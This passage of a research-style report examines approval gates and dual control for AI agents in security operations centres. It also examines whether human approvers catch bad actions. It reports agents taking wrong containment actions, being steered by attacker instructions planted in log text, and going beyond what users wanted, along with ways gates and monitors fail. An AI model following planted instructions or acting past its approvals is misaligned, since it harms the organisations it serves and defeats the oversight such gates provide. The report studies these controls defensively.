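An approver can judge the consequences of a narrow grant in advance, such as permission to isolate any of 40 sales laptops when the EDR tool confirms ransomware. The sales manager can check the list and decide whether losing all 40 for a morning would be tolerable. Nobody can do this for "isolate any machine", which covers the payroll server on payday and servers the company has not yet bought. Once someone grants that permission, no person considers the target, evidence or timing of any later isolation.

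AWS recommends limiting each grant to a specific command, set of parameters or resource. People should be able to audit and revoke the grant, and riskier actions should either need regular reconfirmation or be ineligible for a grant. AiSOC's documentation similarly advises giving each whitelist entry a target prefix and an expiry time, and notifying staff whenever the entry takes effect.

A prefix can match more machines than intended. An entry for machines whose names begin with "PAY" might be meant for the payroll clerks' laptops but would also cover a server called PAY-DB-1. The prefix is also optional, and an entry without one is a blanket approval for that type of action.

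Standing approvals can still meet Santos-Grueiro's proposed stricter test. Each time the agent asks to act, the approval service checks the full request against the recorded grant and issues a new approval for that exact action. If the sales manager revokes the grant at noon, a request at 12:01 fails.

### Break-glass access

Break-glass access is a logged emergency route that lets someone act without the normal approval. If only one approver answers at 2:20 a.m. while the encryption spreads, that person might use it to isolate the payroll server. NIST catalogues such a route as an "audited override". Under the control's text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(10) Audited Override Of Access Control Mechanisms*, each organisation defines who may use the override and under what conditions. NIST gives a threat to human life or to critical business functions as possible grounds.

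The agent should not have emergency access, because that login would let it bypass the approval gate. The login would also be valuable to an intruder, so any use of it should immediately alert several people. The emergency route can skip the second approval but still require the person to name one action and one target. It should not depend on the company's login server, which may be the system under attack.

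The NIST control requires an audit record but sets no deadline for reviewing it. A SOC should set one, perhaps the next working day, and assign the review to someone who took no part in the response. The reviewer can check whether the emergency met the agreed conditions and whether the responder did more than it required. If the emergency route was needed because two approvers missed their calls, the on-call arrangements also need fixing.

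### What the log must hold

Months later, an auditor may need to find out why the payroll server went offline. The table combines the records that AWS recommends with those Kapoor (2025) lists in *Safe SOC Autonomy for Security Automation*, and adds the evidence page and the check of the result.

| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| What did the agent propose? | The exact action, target and scope, with references to the alerts and searches behind it |
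| Why did it need two approvals? | The reasons for the risk level, the rule that applied and the version of the policy |
| What did the approvers see? | The evidence page as it stood then, and the time of each notification |
| Who decided? | Each person's identity, role, decision, reason and time, plus any escalation |
| Did anyone change the request? | The scope before and after the edit |
| Did anyone use break-glass access? | A clear mark on the record |
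| What happened next? | The change made, the check of the result and the way to undo it |

Fatouros and colleagues store references to sensitive evidence instead of copies, which avoids spreading private data. But a reference becomes useless if the mail system deletes the message it points to. For a decision under dual control, the SOC could keep a protected copy of the evidence for as long as it keeps the approval record.

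Their log is append-only, so staff correct a mistake by adding an entry and cannot overwrite the old one. Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces a NIST control that requires two people to approve moving or deleting the audit records an organisation specifies.

The log can also fail at the moment of approval. TYPO3's *Fail-closed approval audit and turn binding* (2026) describes this defect in an AI agent feature for TYPO3, a website management system. If the software could not save an approval, it logged a warning and continued, so a destructive action could run without a record of who approved it. The developers decided that the action should stop instead.

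The same rule is risky in a SOC, because an attacker who disabled the log server could block every response. A second log on separate equipment would let the gate record the approval and continue.

### Proving that a particular person approved

Ordinary approval records identify accounts, not the people using them, so Schrock's draft asks for stronger proof of who made each decision. Each approver has a signing key on a personal device and must unlock the key with a PIN or a biometric, such as a fingerprint, to sign an approval or refusal. The company that runs the approval service does not have the key, so it cannot forge the signature.

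For dual control, each request gets its own random number, which is included in everything the approvers sign. This prevents an attacker from combining one person's approval of Monday's request with another person's approval of an identical request on Tuesday.

The proof is only as reliable as the directory that links keys to people, because whoever controls the directory can register their own key under an approver's name, much as a Global Administrator could appoint a false approver in Intune. The draft therefore requires the organisation, not the operator of the approval service, to control the directory or confirm each new entry.

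A valid signature also does not prove what the person meant to approve. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this the intent gap and argues that more cryptography cannot close it. The gap is especially wide when a person approves a broad goal, such as containing an attack, and a chain of agents chooses the steps. Signing the specific isolation action narrows the gap, provided that the approver's screen shows the real request. Schrock therefore requires the signing software to build the display from the request itself, not from a separate description that the agent could have written. Even then, the signature does not prove that the approver opened the evidence.

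## What tests of gated SOC agents found

Since early 2026, researchers have tested several SOC agents whose actions must pass fixed rules before they take effect. Most tests use simulated or past incidents and count how many forbidden actions get past the rules. These tests give fairly good evidence that rules block the actions they forbid, but very little evidence about the people who approve the rest.

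### How often agents err without a gate

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured what agents do when nothing restricts their actions. In each simulated incident, an attacker phishes a password, moves to other machines and tries to steal data. The agent has 15 steps to search logs, read emails, isolate machines, block internet domains and reset accounts. Four models each worked through 40 incidents. The last column of the table is derived from the two before it.

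| Model | Incidents with any containment action | Incidents with a wrong containment action | Share of incidents with a mistake, when the model acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often also acted against innocent targets. Roughly three in ten of their containment actions were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest error rate mainly because it acted in fewer incidents. When it did act, it made mistakes about as often as DeepSeek did.

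The model looked up trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of containment actions. A gate that required such evidence would have delayed about half of all containment actions, including some correct ones.

Barnes planted misleading text from the attacker in every incident, so error rates may be lower in ordinary work. Newer models may also show more restraint. Barnes calls the simulator "dual-control" because the attacker and defender both change the network, not because two people must approve an action.

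### A ban on disrupting critical systems

Addington (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, describes Agent-Lock, a gate that treats the agent as an untrusted operator. It works in four steps:

1. Before the model reads a log entry, Agent-Lock removes text that looks like an instruction and labels each field with its source.
2. The agent fills in a form, called an action schema, with the type of action, the target, the reason, the risk level and a way to undo the action. It also lists its evidence, with the source and record number of each item.
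3. A policy engine compares the form with records of machines, accounts, maintenance windows and approved changes. It then allows the action, blocks it or escalates it to a person. High-impact actions need evidence from a source with a high enough trust score.
4. Further rules limit sequences of actions. More than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds go to a person, each machine and account has a quota of disruptive actions, and no sequence may cut off the systems used for monitoring and login.

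The central rule blocks any disruptive action against a Tier 0 asset, so an agent that finds an attacker on a domain controller cannot isolate the controller, however strong the evidence. Under the published procedure, a blocked action returns an error to the agent and leaves a log entry, but does not page anyone. A SOC that adopted this rule should add an alert, as it should for G8TED's "deny" outcome.

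Addington proves that the agent cannot disrupt a Tier 0 asset if three assumptions hold:

- The inventory labels every Tier 0 asset correctly.
- Security tools do exactly what the command describes, with no side effects beyond those the system models.
- An attacker can alter at most one log record per decision, and cannot change Agent-Lock's code or the inventory.

The proof is short because the rule checks only the type of action and the target's label, not the logs. An attacker can use a false log entry to change what the agent proposes, but not what the rule blocks. The result therefore holds even without the limit of one altered record.

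The assumption about the inventory is harder to meet. Agent-Lock safely treats unknown machines as Tier 0, but this does not help when the inventory lists a domain controller as an ordinary server. Labels can also be out of date, because Agent-Lock's design updates the inventory every hour and caches labels for up to another hour. A server that has just become critical could therefore keep its old label for about two hours.

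The assumption about side effects is also doubtful. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), which tested defensive agents on a realistic practice network, reports that defenders' actions sometimes failed and could have unintended effects. Addington's examples of disruptive actions include isolating a machine and revoking a user's access, but not blocking an address, so the agent could block an address instead of isolating a machine, as in AiSOC. The rule that protects login systems from sequences of actions should catch this substitution, but the proof of the Tier 0 ban does not cover it.

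For less critical machines, safety depends partly on the trust scores, which change with experience. If τ is a source's current score and η sets how fast it changes, then:

new τ = (1 − η)τ + η after a good outcome

new τ = (1 − η)τ after a bad outcome

Suppose a source's trust score starts at 0.5, η is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.8. Nine good outcomes in a row raise the score to 0.81, and the agent may then use that source to justify a high-impact action. An attacker who controlled the source could send accurate reports until its score passed the threshold. The Tier 0 ban would still hold, because it does not depend on trust scores.

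### How much zero violations can prove

Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 invented incidents, running each five times. The incidents combine network traffic from a public dataset with made-up SIEM records. The test compared GPT-4 without a gate, GPT-4 with only a check that the form was valid, and GPT-4 with Agent-Lock.

| Measure | No gate | Form check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to real threats (20 cases) | 98% | 96% | 94% |
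| Violations in harmless but unusual activity (15 cases) | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Violations in cases with planted instructions (10) or false logs that implicate internal machines (5) | 22% | 18% | 0% |

A violation is a destructive or incorrect action that the agent carried out. Agent-Lock eliminated violations in this test with modest drawbacks. It blocked 6% of valid responses and added an average of 54 milliseconds to the two to five seconds that the model needed to respond.

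Each 0% rests on only 15 distinct cases. If the true violation rate were p and the cases were independent, the chance of seeing no violations would be (1 − p)¹⁵. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

The true rate in similar cases could be as high as 18%. Repeating each case five times does not give 75 independent cases, because a rule that blocks an action once will usually block it again. The Tier 0 ban does not need statistical support, because a fixed rule blocks every action it covers if the action is labelled correctly. The uncertainty is about mistakes that no such rule covers.

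One of the other results is hard to reconcile with the table. When Addington turned off the check on the source of evidence, 8 of the 10 planted instructions succeeded. This would be a violation rate of at least 53% in that group of 15 cases, compared with 22% for an agent with no gate, but removing one check should not make a gate worse than having none. The figures could agree if a case counted as a failure when any of its five runs failed, but Addington does not explain how failures were counted.

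The experiment tested only the policy engine's checks on individual actions. Addington left the limits on sequences of actions for later work. Agent-Lock can also require approval from several people, which is its closest feature to dual control, but no group of test cases targets it. Addington also does not report how many actions the gate escalated to a person. That number matters for judging the result because a gate could achieve 0% by sending every doubtful case to an analyst.

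### Policy in the prompt and policy in software

A SOC could try the simpler safeguard of writing its approval policy into the agent's instructions. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 closed incidents from one SOC in the financial sector. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each drafted two response plans per incident, one with the policy text and one without, for a total of 800 plans. The models could propose, but not carry out, five actions: collecting forensic evidence, isolating a machine, resetting administrator passwords, blocking an outgoing address and restoring a machine.

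A separate program, the verifier, then checked each plan against fixed rules. The rules required approval to isolate or restore a machine. They also required isolation after one particular sign of remote control, and evidence collection before a restoration, but neither of these requirements applied to the plans tested. The table shows the share of plans that broke at least one rule.

| Model | Without the policy text | With the policy text |
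|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The same text had opposite effects on the two models, and Barbieri and colleagues do not establish why. They list possible causes, including the providers' own safeguards and differences in how the models rank instructions or plan their work. The main result to explain is Claude's, because its change was much larger. Claude broke the rules in 102 more plans out of 200, while GPT-5.2 broke them in 14 fewer, a change the researchers describe as borderline.

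The answer format may be part of the reason. Each model had to return a plain list of actions and could not mark one as "only after approval". The instructions also stated that an analyst would review the plan. A model given the sentence "restoring a machine requires approval" could reasonably list the restoration for the analyst to approve or refuse, but the verifier would count this as a violation. Another model might leave the restoration out because of the same sentence. This explanation is untested. Researchers could check it by adding an approval field to the answer format and repeating the experiment.

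The verifier was much more predictable than the prompt. It always made the same corrections to the same plan. It removed 466 unapproved actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations), and three repeats of the whole experiment gave similar totals. These results agree with Santos-Grueiro's finding that models do not reliably check whether they are authorised to act, even when their instructions state the rule.

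### What SOCpilot counts as a violation

The entire 87% depends on counting a proposal to isolate or restore a machine as a violation when the incident record contains no approval. The records do not include real approval logs. Barbieri and colleagues inferred approvals from the tasks analysts had recorded, so an isolation the analyst had also carried out counted as approved.

The models proposed 431 restorations and 35 isolations that the analysts had not made. These numbers exactly match the violation counts, so a "violation" in this study is a proposal for a restricted action that the analyst did not take.

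Restorations make up 92% of the violations, and no analyst's record includes a restoration. A model could avoid these violations only by never proposing to restore a machine. But restoring a machine is a normal last step in responding to an attack, and an IT department may do it without recording it in the SOC's system. If restorations did not count as violations, at most 35 of the 800 plans (4.4%) would contain one. Even if all 35 were among Claude's 200 plans with the policy text, the violation rate for those plans would be 17.5% instead of 87%.

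The analysts' own rate was zero in 200 incidents, but this also follows from the method. Any isolation they carried out counted as approved, so the figure is not evidence that they always asked for permission.

The study's finding that the verifier did no harm has the same weakness. Barbieri and colleagues report that removing the 466 actions did not reduce the share of analysts' steps that the plans covered. The analysts had taken none of those actions, so removing them could not have reduced that share and was bound to make the plans more similar to the analysts' work.

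In a SOC with a working approval gate, these proposals would be requests for approval, about 58 for every 100 plans overall and 91 for every 100 plans from Claude with the policy text. Barbieri and colleagues also tried deferring the actions to an analyst instead of removing them. This kept the same coverage of the analysts' steps but left more proposals to review.

An approval gate also cannot restore steps that a model leaves out. In 515 of the 800 plans, the model omitted an administrator password reset that the analyst had made. The omission could let an attacker who has stolen the password return. A rule could make the reset mandatory, as the verifier can for isolation, but someone would first have to define when a reset is necessary.

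### Wrong choices from a safe list

The models in *SOCpilot* proposed only actions from their list of five, but many of their plans differed from the analysts' decisions. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* tests a similar restriction on an agent connected to real response tools. The model can only choose to block an address, end a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a prepared script. It supplies the target, and ordinary software checks the target's format and writes the command.

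The researchers imitated three attacks, which produced 54 alerts.

| Attack | Alerts | Actions proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords | 26 | 36 address blocks | All correct |
| Taking remote control of a machine | 14 | 1 command to end a process | Right kind of action, wrong target |
| Using a stolen account | 14 | 4 address blocks | Wrong kind of action; the account stayed active |

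The researchers had set the system to require manual approval for every action, so it held all 41 and carried out none. They conclude that it stopped both kinds of error, but under that setting no error could have reached a machine.

Without that setting, according to the researchers, the format check would have rejected the wrong process. The software would have carried out the four address blocks because they were valid commands. The blocks might have stopped the attacker's current connection, but the attacker could have used the stolen account from another address.

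The missing responses are at least as serious. The remote-control and stolen-account attacks produced 28 alerts, but the agent proposed only five actions, none of them fully correct. An approver who saw only these five requests would not know that the agent had failed to respond to the other alerts.

The format check is also weaker than Agent-Lock's ban on disrupting Tier 0 assets. It can confirm that a target is a valid internet address, but it can't distinguish an attacker's address from that of the company's DNS server. The permitted actions also include deleting files and disabling users, so a SOC still needs to check how important the target is.

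A separate filter screens log text for instructions planted by attackers. In tests, it caught 94.5% of 200 planted instructions, compared with 25% for the model alone, and wrongly flagged one of 1,000 harmless log lines. But it increased the median processing time from 0.3 to 14 seconds. A faster version took 0.18 seconds but caught only 58%. Even the slower filter missed 11 planted instructions, so the checks on actions are still necessary.

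*AgentSOC* tries to improve the choice itself by scoring each option:

score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

In its worked example, an attacker uses a finance employee's stolen password. Isolating the employee's computer scores 0.599, disabling the account scores 0.498 and monitoring scores 0.105, so the system recommends isolation. The example doesn't test the trade-off between containment and impact that the formula is supposed to handle, because isolation has both the better containment estimate (0.92 against 0.84) and the lower impact estimate (0.15 against 0.30). Isolation therefore scores higher than disabling the account whatever positive weights the SOC chooses.

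The researchers ran this example on a simulated network of 50 connected points, without carrying out any action. The run took about half a second, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. The design sends high-impact plans to an analyst, but the researchers did not test that step.

### When the gate rejects a useful response

A gate that rejects every invalid request can also let an attack succeed. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested such a gate in 18 runs of a simulated attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group. The agent had to end its investigation with a structured report, and software blocked the attacker's connection only if the report was valid and requested a permitted action.

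In 13 runs, the gate accepted the report and blocked the connection 26 to 76 seconds after the agent started work. By then, the attacker had infected one machine and stolen no files. In four runs, the gate rejected the agent's answer because it did not end with a valid report. In the remaining run, the agent submitted a valid report but did not confirm an attack. The attacks in all five of these runs ran to completion, with seven machines infected and four files stolen.

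One rejected answer came from a model that had produced eight structured reports during its investigation but included none in its final answer. Accepting an earlier report might have stopped the attack, but the agent's conclusions could have changed since then. It would be safer to ask the model for a corrected report and page an analyst at the same time.

Containment varied widely by model. GPT-5.2 contained the attack in all six of its runs, Claude 3.5 Haiku in five and GPT-4o mini in two. A SOC that changes its model should therefore retest whether the gate can read the new model's reports.

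All 13 blocks hit the right target, but every run contained a real attack, so the experiment cannot show how often the agent would block legitimate traffic on an ordinary day. The gate did not check during the run whether the target appeared in the evidence, but the researchers checked this afterwards from the recorded searches.

### Confidence in place of an approver

A SOC could require fewer approvals by letting an agent act alone when its confidence is high. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulates this with 73 attack cases from a two-day run. Under one policy, a simulated person reviews every alert after a realistic delay. Under the other, the system isolates the affected machine or account when the model is at least 80% confident of an attack, closes the alert when the model classifies it as harmless, and sends the rest to a person.

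| Result | Person reviews every alert | Automatic above 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic response was about three times as fast but contained roughly half as many attacks. It contained fewer partly because the model closed alerts about real attacks, which a gate on containment actions does not catch.

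The automatic policy also took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity. It once isolated an engineer who was working on an incident. Raising the threshold to 95% reduced this to 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrong on average. That is about one in eleven, although a 95% threshold might suggest at most one in twenty. The study concludes that automatic containment suits only a narrow set of high-confidence actions with a small blast radius. *SENTINEL-RL* has a similar rule that an agent may take only reversible actions on its own.

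*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) adds budgets, or limits on the burden an agent's actions may impose. In its simulations, the agent hands over to a person when it exhausts a budget or has low confidence. Some versions also measure the burden of asking a person. According to the study, each SOC should set its own budgets to suit its service requirements and the number of analysts available, because the values in the simulation are only stress tests.

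### An agent in a working SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that investigates alerts and drafts reports. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC for about 14 months and built the agent. Six other analysts then used it on live alerts, across 108 tickets. The agent could search logs and look up addresses but could not change any system, so the SOC needed no approval gate.

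The analysts trusted the agent's evidence more than its judgement. They reused at least part of its text in 91% of tickets, but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. In 34 tickets, they deleted the action it recommended and closed the case without one.

Analysts deleted recommendations more often than it appears from the total. The agent judged 38 alerts harmless and recommended no action, so analysts had nothing to delete. In the 70 tickets where the agent was uncertain or suspected an attack, analysts deleted the recommendation almost half the time. In two of those cases, somebody had already taken the action.

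Local knowledge explains many of the disagreements. Fifteen alerts that the agent called uncertain involved the same kind of encrypted tunnel. Analysts knew that students often set up these tunnels on their own devices, but the agent had no record of this. An approver with the same knowledge could stop an unnecessary block that an approver from outside the university might well approve.

The study does not show how often the analysts were right. Nobody independently checked their decisions, and they chose which tickets to give the agent. Three people handled 100 of the 108 tickets. When the analysts changed the agent's recommendations, they never added an action or chose a stronger one. This could mean that the agent was too cautious about harmless activity, or that busy analysts preferred to close tickets.

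During the first four weeks, analysts tried the agent on only three tickets, and they did not accept its text summaries of search results as evidence. Use of the agent rose sharply after the researchers added screenshots taken directly from the original tools. Analysts kept at least some of these screenshots in 90% of later tickets. An approval page could include such screenshots so that approvers can check the evidence without repeating the search.

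### What a test of approvers would need

None of these experiments had a person approve or refuse an action an agent was about to take. They can show whether rules stop listed actions, but not whether approvers decide well or whether two approvers do better than one. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) recommends measuring technical behaviour, people's work and management controls separately. A gate could block every forbidden action and still fail in practice by delaying too many legitimate tasks or encouraging analysts to rely on the AI.

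Other studies with human participants measure investigation instead of approval. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) found that analysts who used Dropzone AI's product completed simulated investigations 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurately. Cai and colleagues plan to score agents on the containment actions they recommend during a ransomware attack, but people would only supervise.

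*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) offers a better model for testing approvers. Researchers randomly divided 167 analysts into three groups, each of which judged 25 emails. One group saw the emails in random order. Another saw them in an order set by an AI agent, along with its verdicts and reasons. A third saw the agent's order but not its verdicts. This design separates the effect of sorting the emails from the effect of seeing the agent's verdicts. A similar experiment could give some approvers the agent's summary and others only the original evidence, and compare single approvers with pairs.

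Such an experiment would need many bad requests. Suppose single approvers miss 20% of them and pairs miss 12%, as in the earlier example of dual control with correlated errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, each group would have to judge about 330 bad requests, or more if each person judged many of them. If only 2% of real requests were bad, each group would have to review more than 16,000 requests to see that many. Researchers would have to plant bad requests in a simulation instead, but seeing so many may make approvers more suspicious than they would be at work.

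## Whether human approvers catch bad actions

An approval gate gives a person the chance to stop a bad action. The argument for relying on that person has four premises:

- The approver has time to examine the request.
- The approver has information that the agent lacks or has ignored.
- The approver judges independently of the agent and of any other approver.
- The approver is willing to refuse.

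In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, SOC practitioners ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater concern than hallucinations. The study proposes experiments comparing senior and junior analysts working under time pressure, with and without AI. Until someone runs them, the best evidence comes from flight simulators, hospital wards and software teams.

### When the correct information is on the screen

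*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system even when other information contradicts it. This bias can lead to commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. For example, an approver might accept a mistaken request to isolate a server. It can also lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, such as when an analyst overlooks an intruder after the agent has closed the alert.

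In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both errors in a simple flight simulator. Eighty students had to keep a marker on a moving target, watch gauges and report when the aircraft passed points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the other instruments never did.

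The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid recommended the wrong response on six other occasions, and the students who had it followed those recommendations an average of 3.92 times.

The aid still raised overall accuracy from 84% to 89%, because it was usually right. But the students with the aid did much worse on the cases where it was wrong, and those are the cases an approver is there to catch. A SOC could see a similar improvement after introducing an agent and conclude that analyst and agent work well together, even if its analysts were missing the agent's errors.

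These results count against the premise about information. The students saw correct readings and knew they were correct, but often followed the aid anyway, even though on average they thought it was less reliable than it was. They were beginners with nothing at stake, but Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted among pilots in a related simulator study.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. An approval page would create the same imbalance if approving a request took one click but refusing it required a written explanation.

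### Two people checking the same system

Skitka then compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the same simulator. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. However, the partners shared a display, and only one pressed the buttons, while the other also had arithmetic problems to solve. The experiment is therefore better evidence about two people sharing a screen than about two people who approve separately.

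In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 participants run a simulated chemical plant in which an automated system diagnosed the state of each reaction chamber and proposed an action. Participants could check each diagnosis by opening two raw readings, but they had two other tasks to do at the same time. Some worked alone. The others knew that a partner behind a dividing wall was checking the same diagnoses, and that only the team's result would count.

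The table gives the average number of full checks as a share of the 144 diagnoses, and its last row is a calculation rather than a result.

| Who checked | Share of diagnoses fully checked |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 78% |
| One member of a pair | 59% |
| At least one member of a pair | 87% |
| At least one of two people, if each had checked as often as a person working alone | 95% |

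The difference between 78% and 87% was not statistically significant, but an experiment this small could easily miss a real benefit. The automated system also made no mistakes during the test, so the figures measure how often people checked and not how many errors they caught.

Both partners skipped the same diagnosis in 13% of cases, less than the 17% expected if each had skipped 41% at random. The pairs lost most of their advantage because each person did less. The joint-miss formula for dual control does not capture this, because it treats each approver's miss rate as fixed. Putting two approvers in separate rooms might make their mistakes less correlated but still leave both checking less carefully than if each were the only approver.

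Psychologists call this reduced effort social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments, in which the automation did fail. People working in pairs who expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs did better. A SOC that uses dual control should therefore measure each approver's performance separately and tell them so.

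Adding a third or fourth approver could make approval less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation in which the political scientist Scott Sagan assumes that each extra person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. In that calculation, teams of two or three still outperform one person, but larger teams eventually do worse. Because the 15% is assumed, the calculation shows only that the harm is possible.

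### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. This is probably the closest everyday equivalent of dual control, because two trained people must agree before an action that may be impossible to undo. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara) defines the procedure as two qualified professionals checking independently.

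The evidence that double checking works is weak. Koyama and colleagues' systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found too little evidence to conclude that it reduces errors or harm. Patient Safety Solutions notes that only three of the review's 13 studies were of good quality, and only one of those found a significant association. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic study that recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one, but the study's researchers questioned whether so small a difference mattered clinically.

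Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving medicines to children in hospital. According to their abstract, reproduced in IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors*, the nurses nearly always did the required double-check but rarely did it independently. Most checks were "primed", meaning the second nurse already knew what the first had concluded. Primed checks did not reduce errors compared with a single check.

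Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 medicines. If double-checking prevented 0.86 errors per 1,000, as in the classic study, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different hospitals. It suggests reserving second checks for medicines where one mistake could be severe. The same reasoning supports reserving dual control for a few response actions.

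In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices disagrees with the pessimistic reading, arguing that the review reveals a shortage of high-quality studies and that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. The objection is fair, because studies of primed checks cannot show that independent ones fail. But hospitals that ordered independent checks mostly got primed ones, and a SOC whose policy requires two approvers should expect the same unless its software keeps their decisions separate.

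Urgency makes checking harder. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, all 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the incorrect step but didn't notice the error, and in the other 15 they apparently didn't check that step. A checklist could help with skipped steps, but approvers who look at a mistake and miss it need clearer evidence or more expertise.

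*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review, warns that a documented check may not have been independent. Among the reasons it lists for nurses skipping or weakening the check are interruptions, the lack of a second nurse and a low sense of risk. Similar conditions are likely in a SOC at night, and the log would still show two approvals even if the second approver had not checked the action independently.

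### How people answer an agent's requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest direct test of approvers. Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary permission request on screen with a clearly dangerous command, which could never run.

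143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer protecting a familiar server might catch many more dangerous commands. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. But an analyst who caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did would still miss nearly half.

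These testers would have added little to the classifier. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, so requiring both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A SOC that adds a human approver behind an automated check should therefore find out whether the person catches anything the software misses.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people carefully review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves rather than rely on the classifier. But the experiment with 1,053 testers measured ordinary review, which was not careful.

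Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. A perfect approver would approve 99% if only 1% of requests were bad, so the high approval rate alone is not strong evidence of carelessness. Users reject far more of the plans Claude presents (39%), so they are evidently willing to refuse an agent, at least when they can judge its proposal as a whole. However, rejecting a plan may only mean preferring a different approach.

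Many users turn off some or all approval requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands (text instructions to the operating system). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

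Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to monitoring the work. That may be right, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or to stop an agent that was slow or doing too much (17%). Monitoring also works better for software development than for containment, because a programmer can usually discard a bad edit, whereas an isolated payroll server goes offline as soon as the command runs.

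*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how 400 reviewers of code written by AI agents changed with experience, using 11,429 of their reviews. They approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same period, the number of inline comments they left per review fell by 22%.

The reviewers may have become careless, or the agents may have improved. The agents' makers updated them during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. Easier work does not explain the rise in approvals, because the changes stayed about the same size, and neither does general leniency, because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues consider the drop in comments a sign of habit, but a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on, which weakens that evidence.

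Some approvers lacked the information they needed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved requests that showed a command but not its effect on the files; some involved both.

Even a clear description of an action may not be enough for an approver to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed may lie outside the action. For example, blocking one internet address could look harmless to an approver who does not know that the agent has already blocked the backup connection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that approval requests can also mislead the people who read them.

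There is less evidence from security teams. In an exercise run by Mohsin and colleagues, analysts gradually gave the CyberAlly assistant more freedom. Their trust may have been justified, or they may have been starting to rely on the assistant out of habit. Only testing the analysts with planted mistakes could show which.

### The arithmetic of approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests. Suppose an analyst receives 200 requests in an eight-hour shift and spends two minutes on each:

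200 × 2 minutes = 400 minutes = 6 hours 40 minutes

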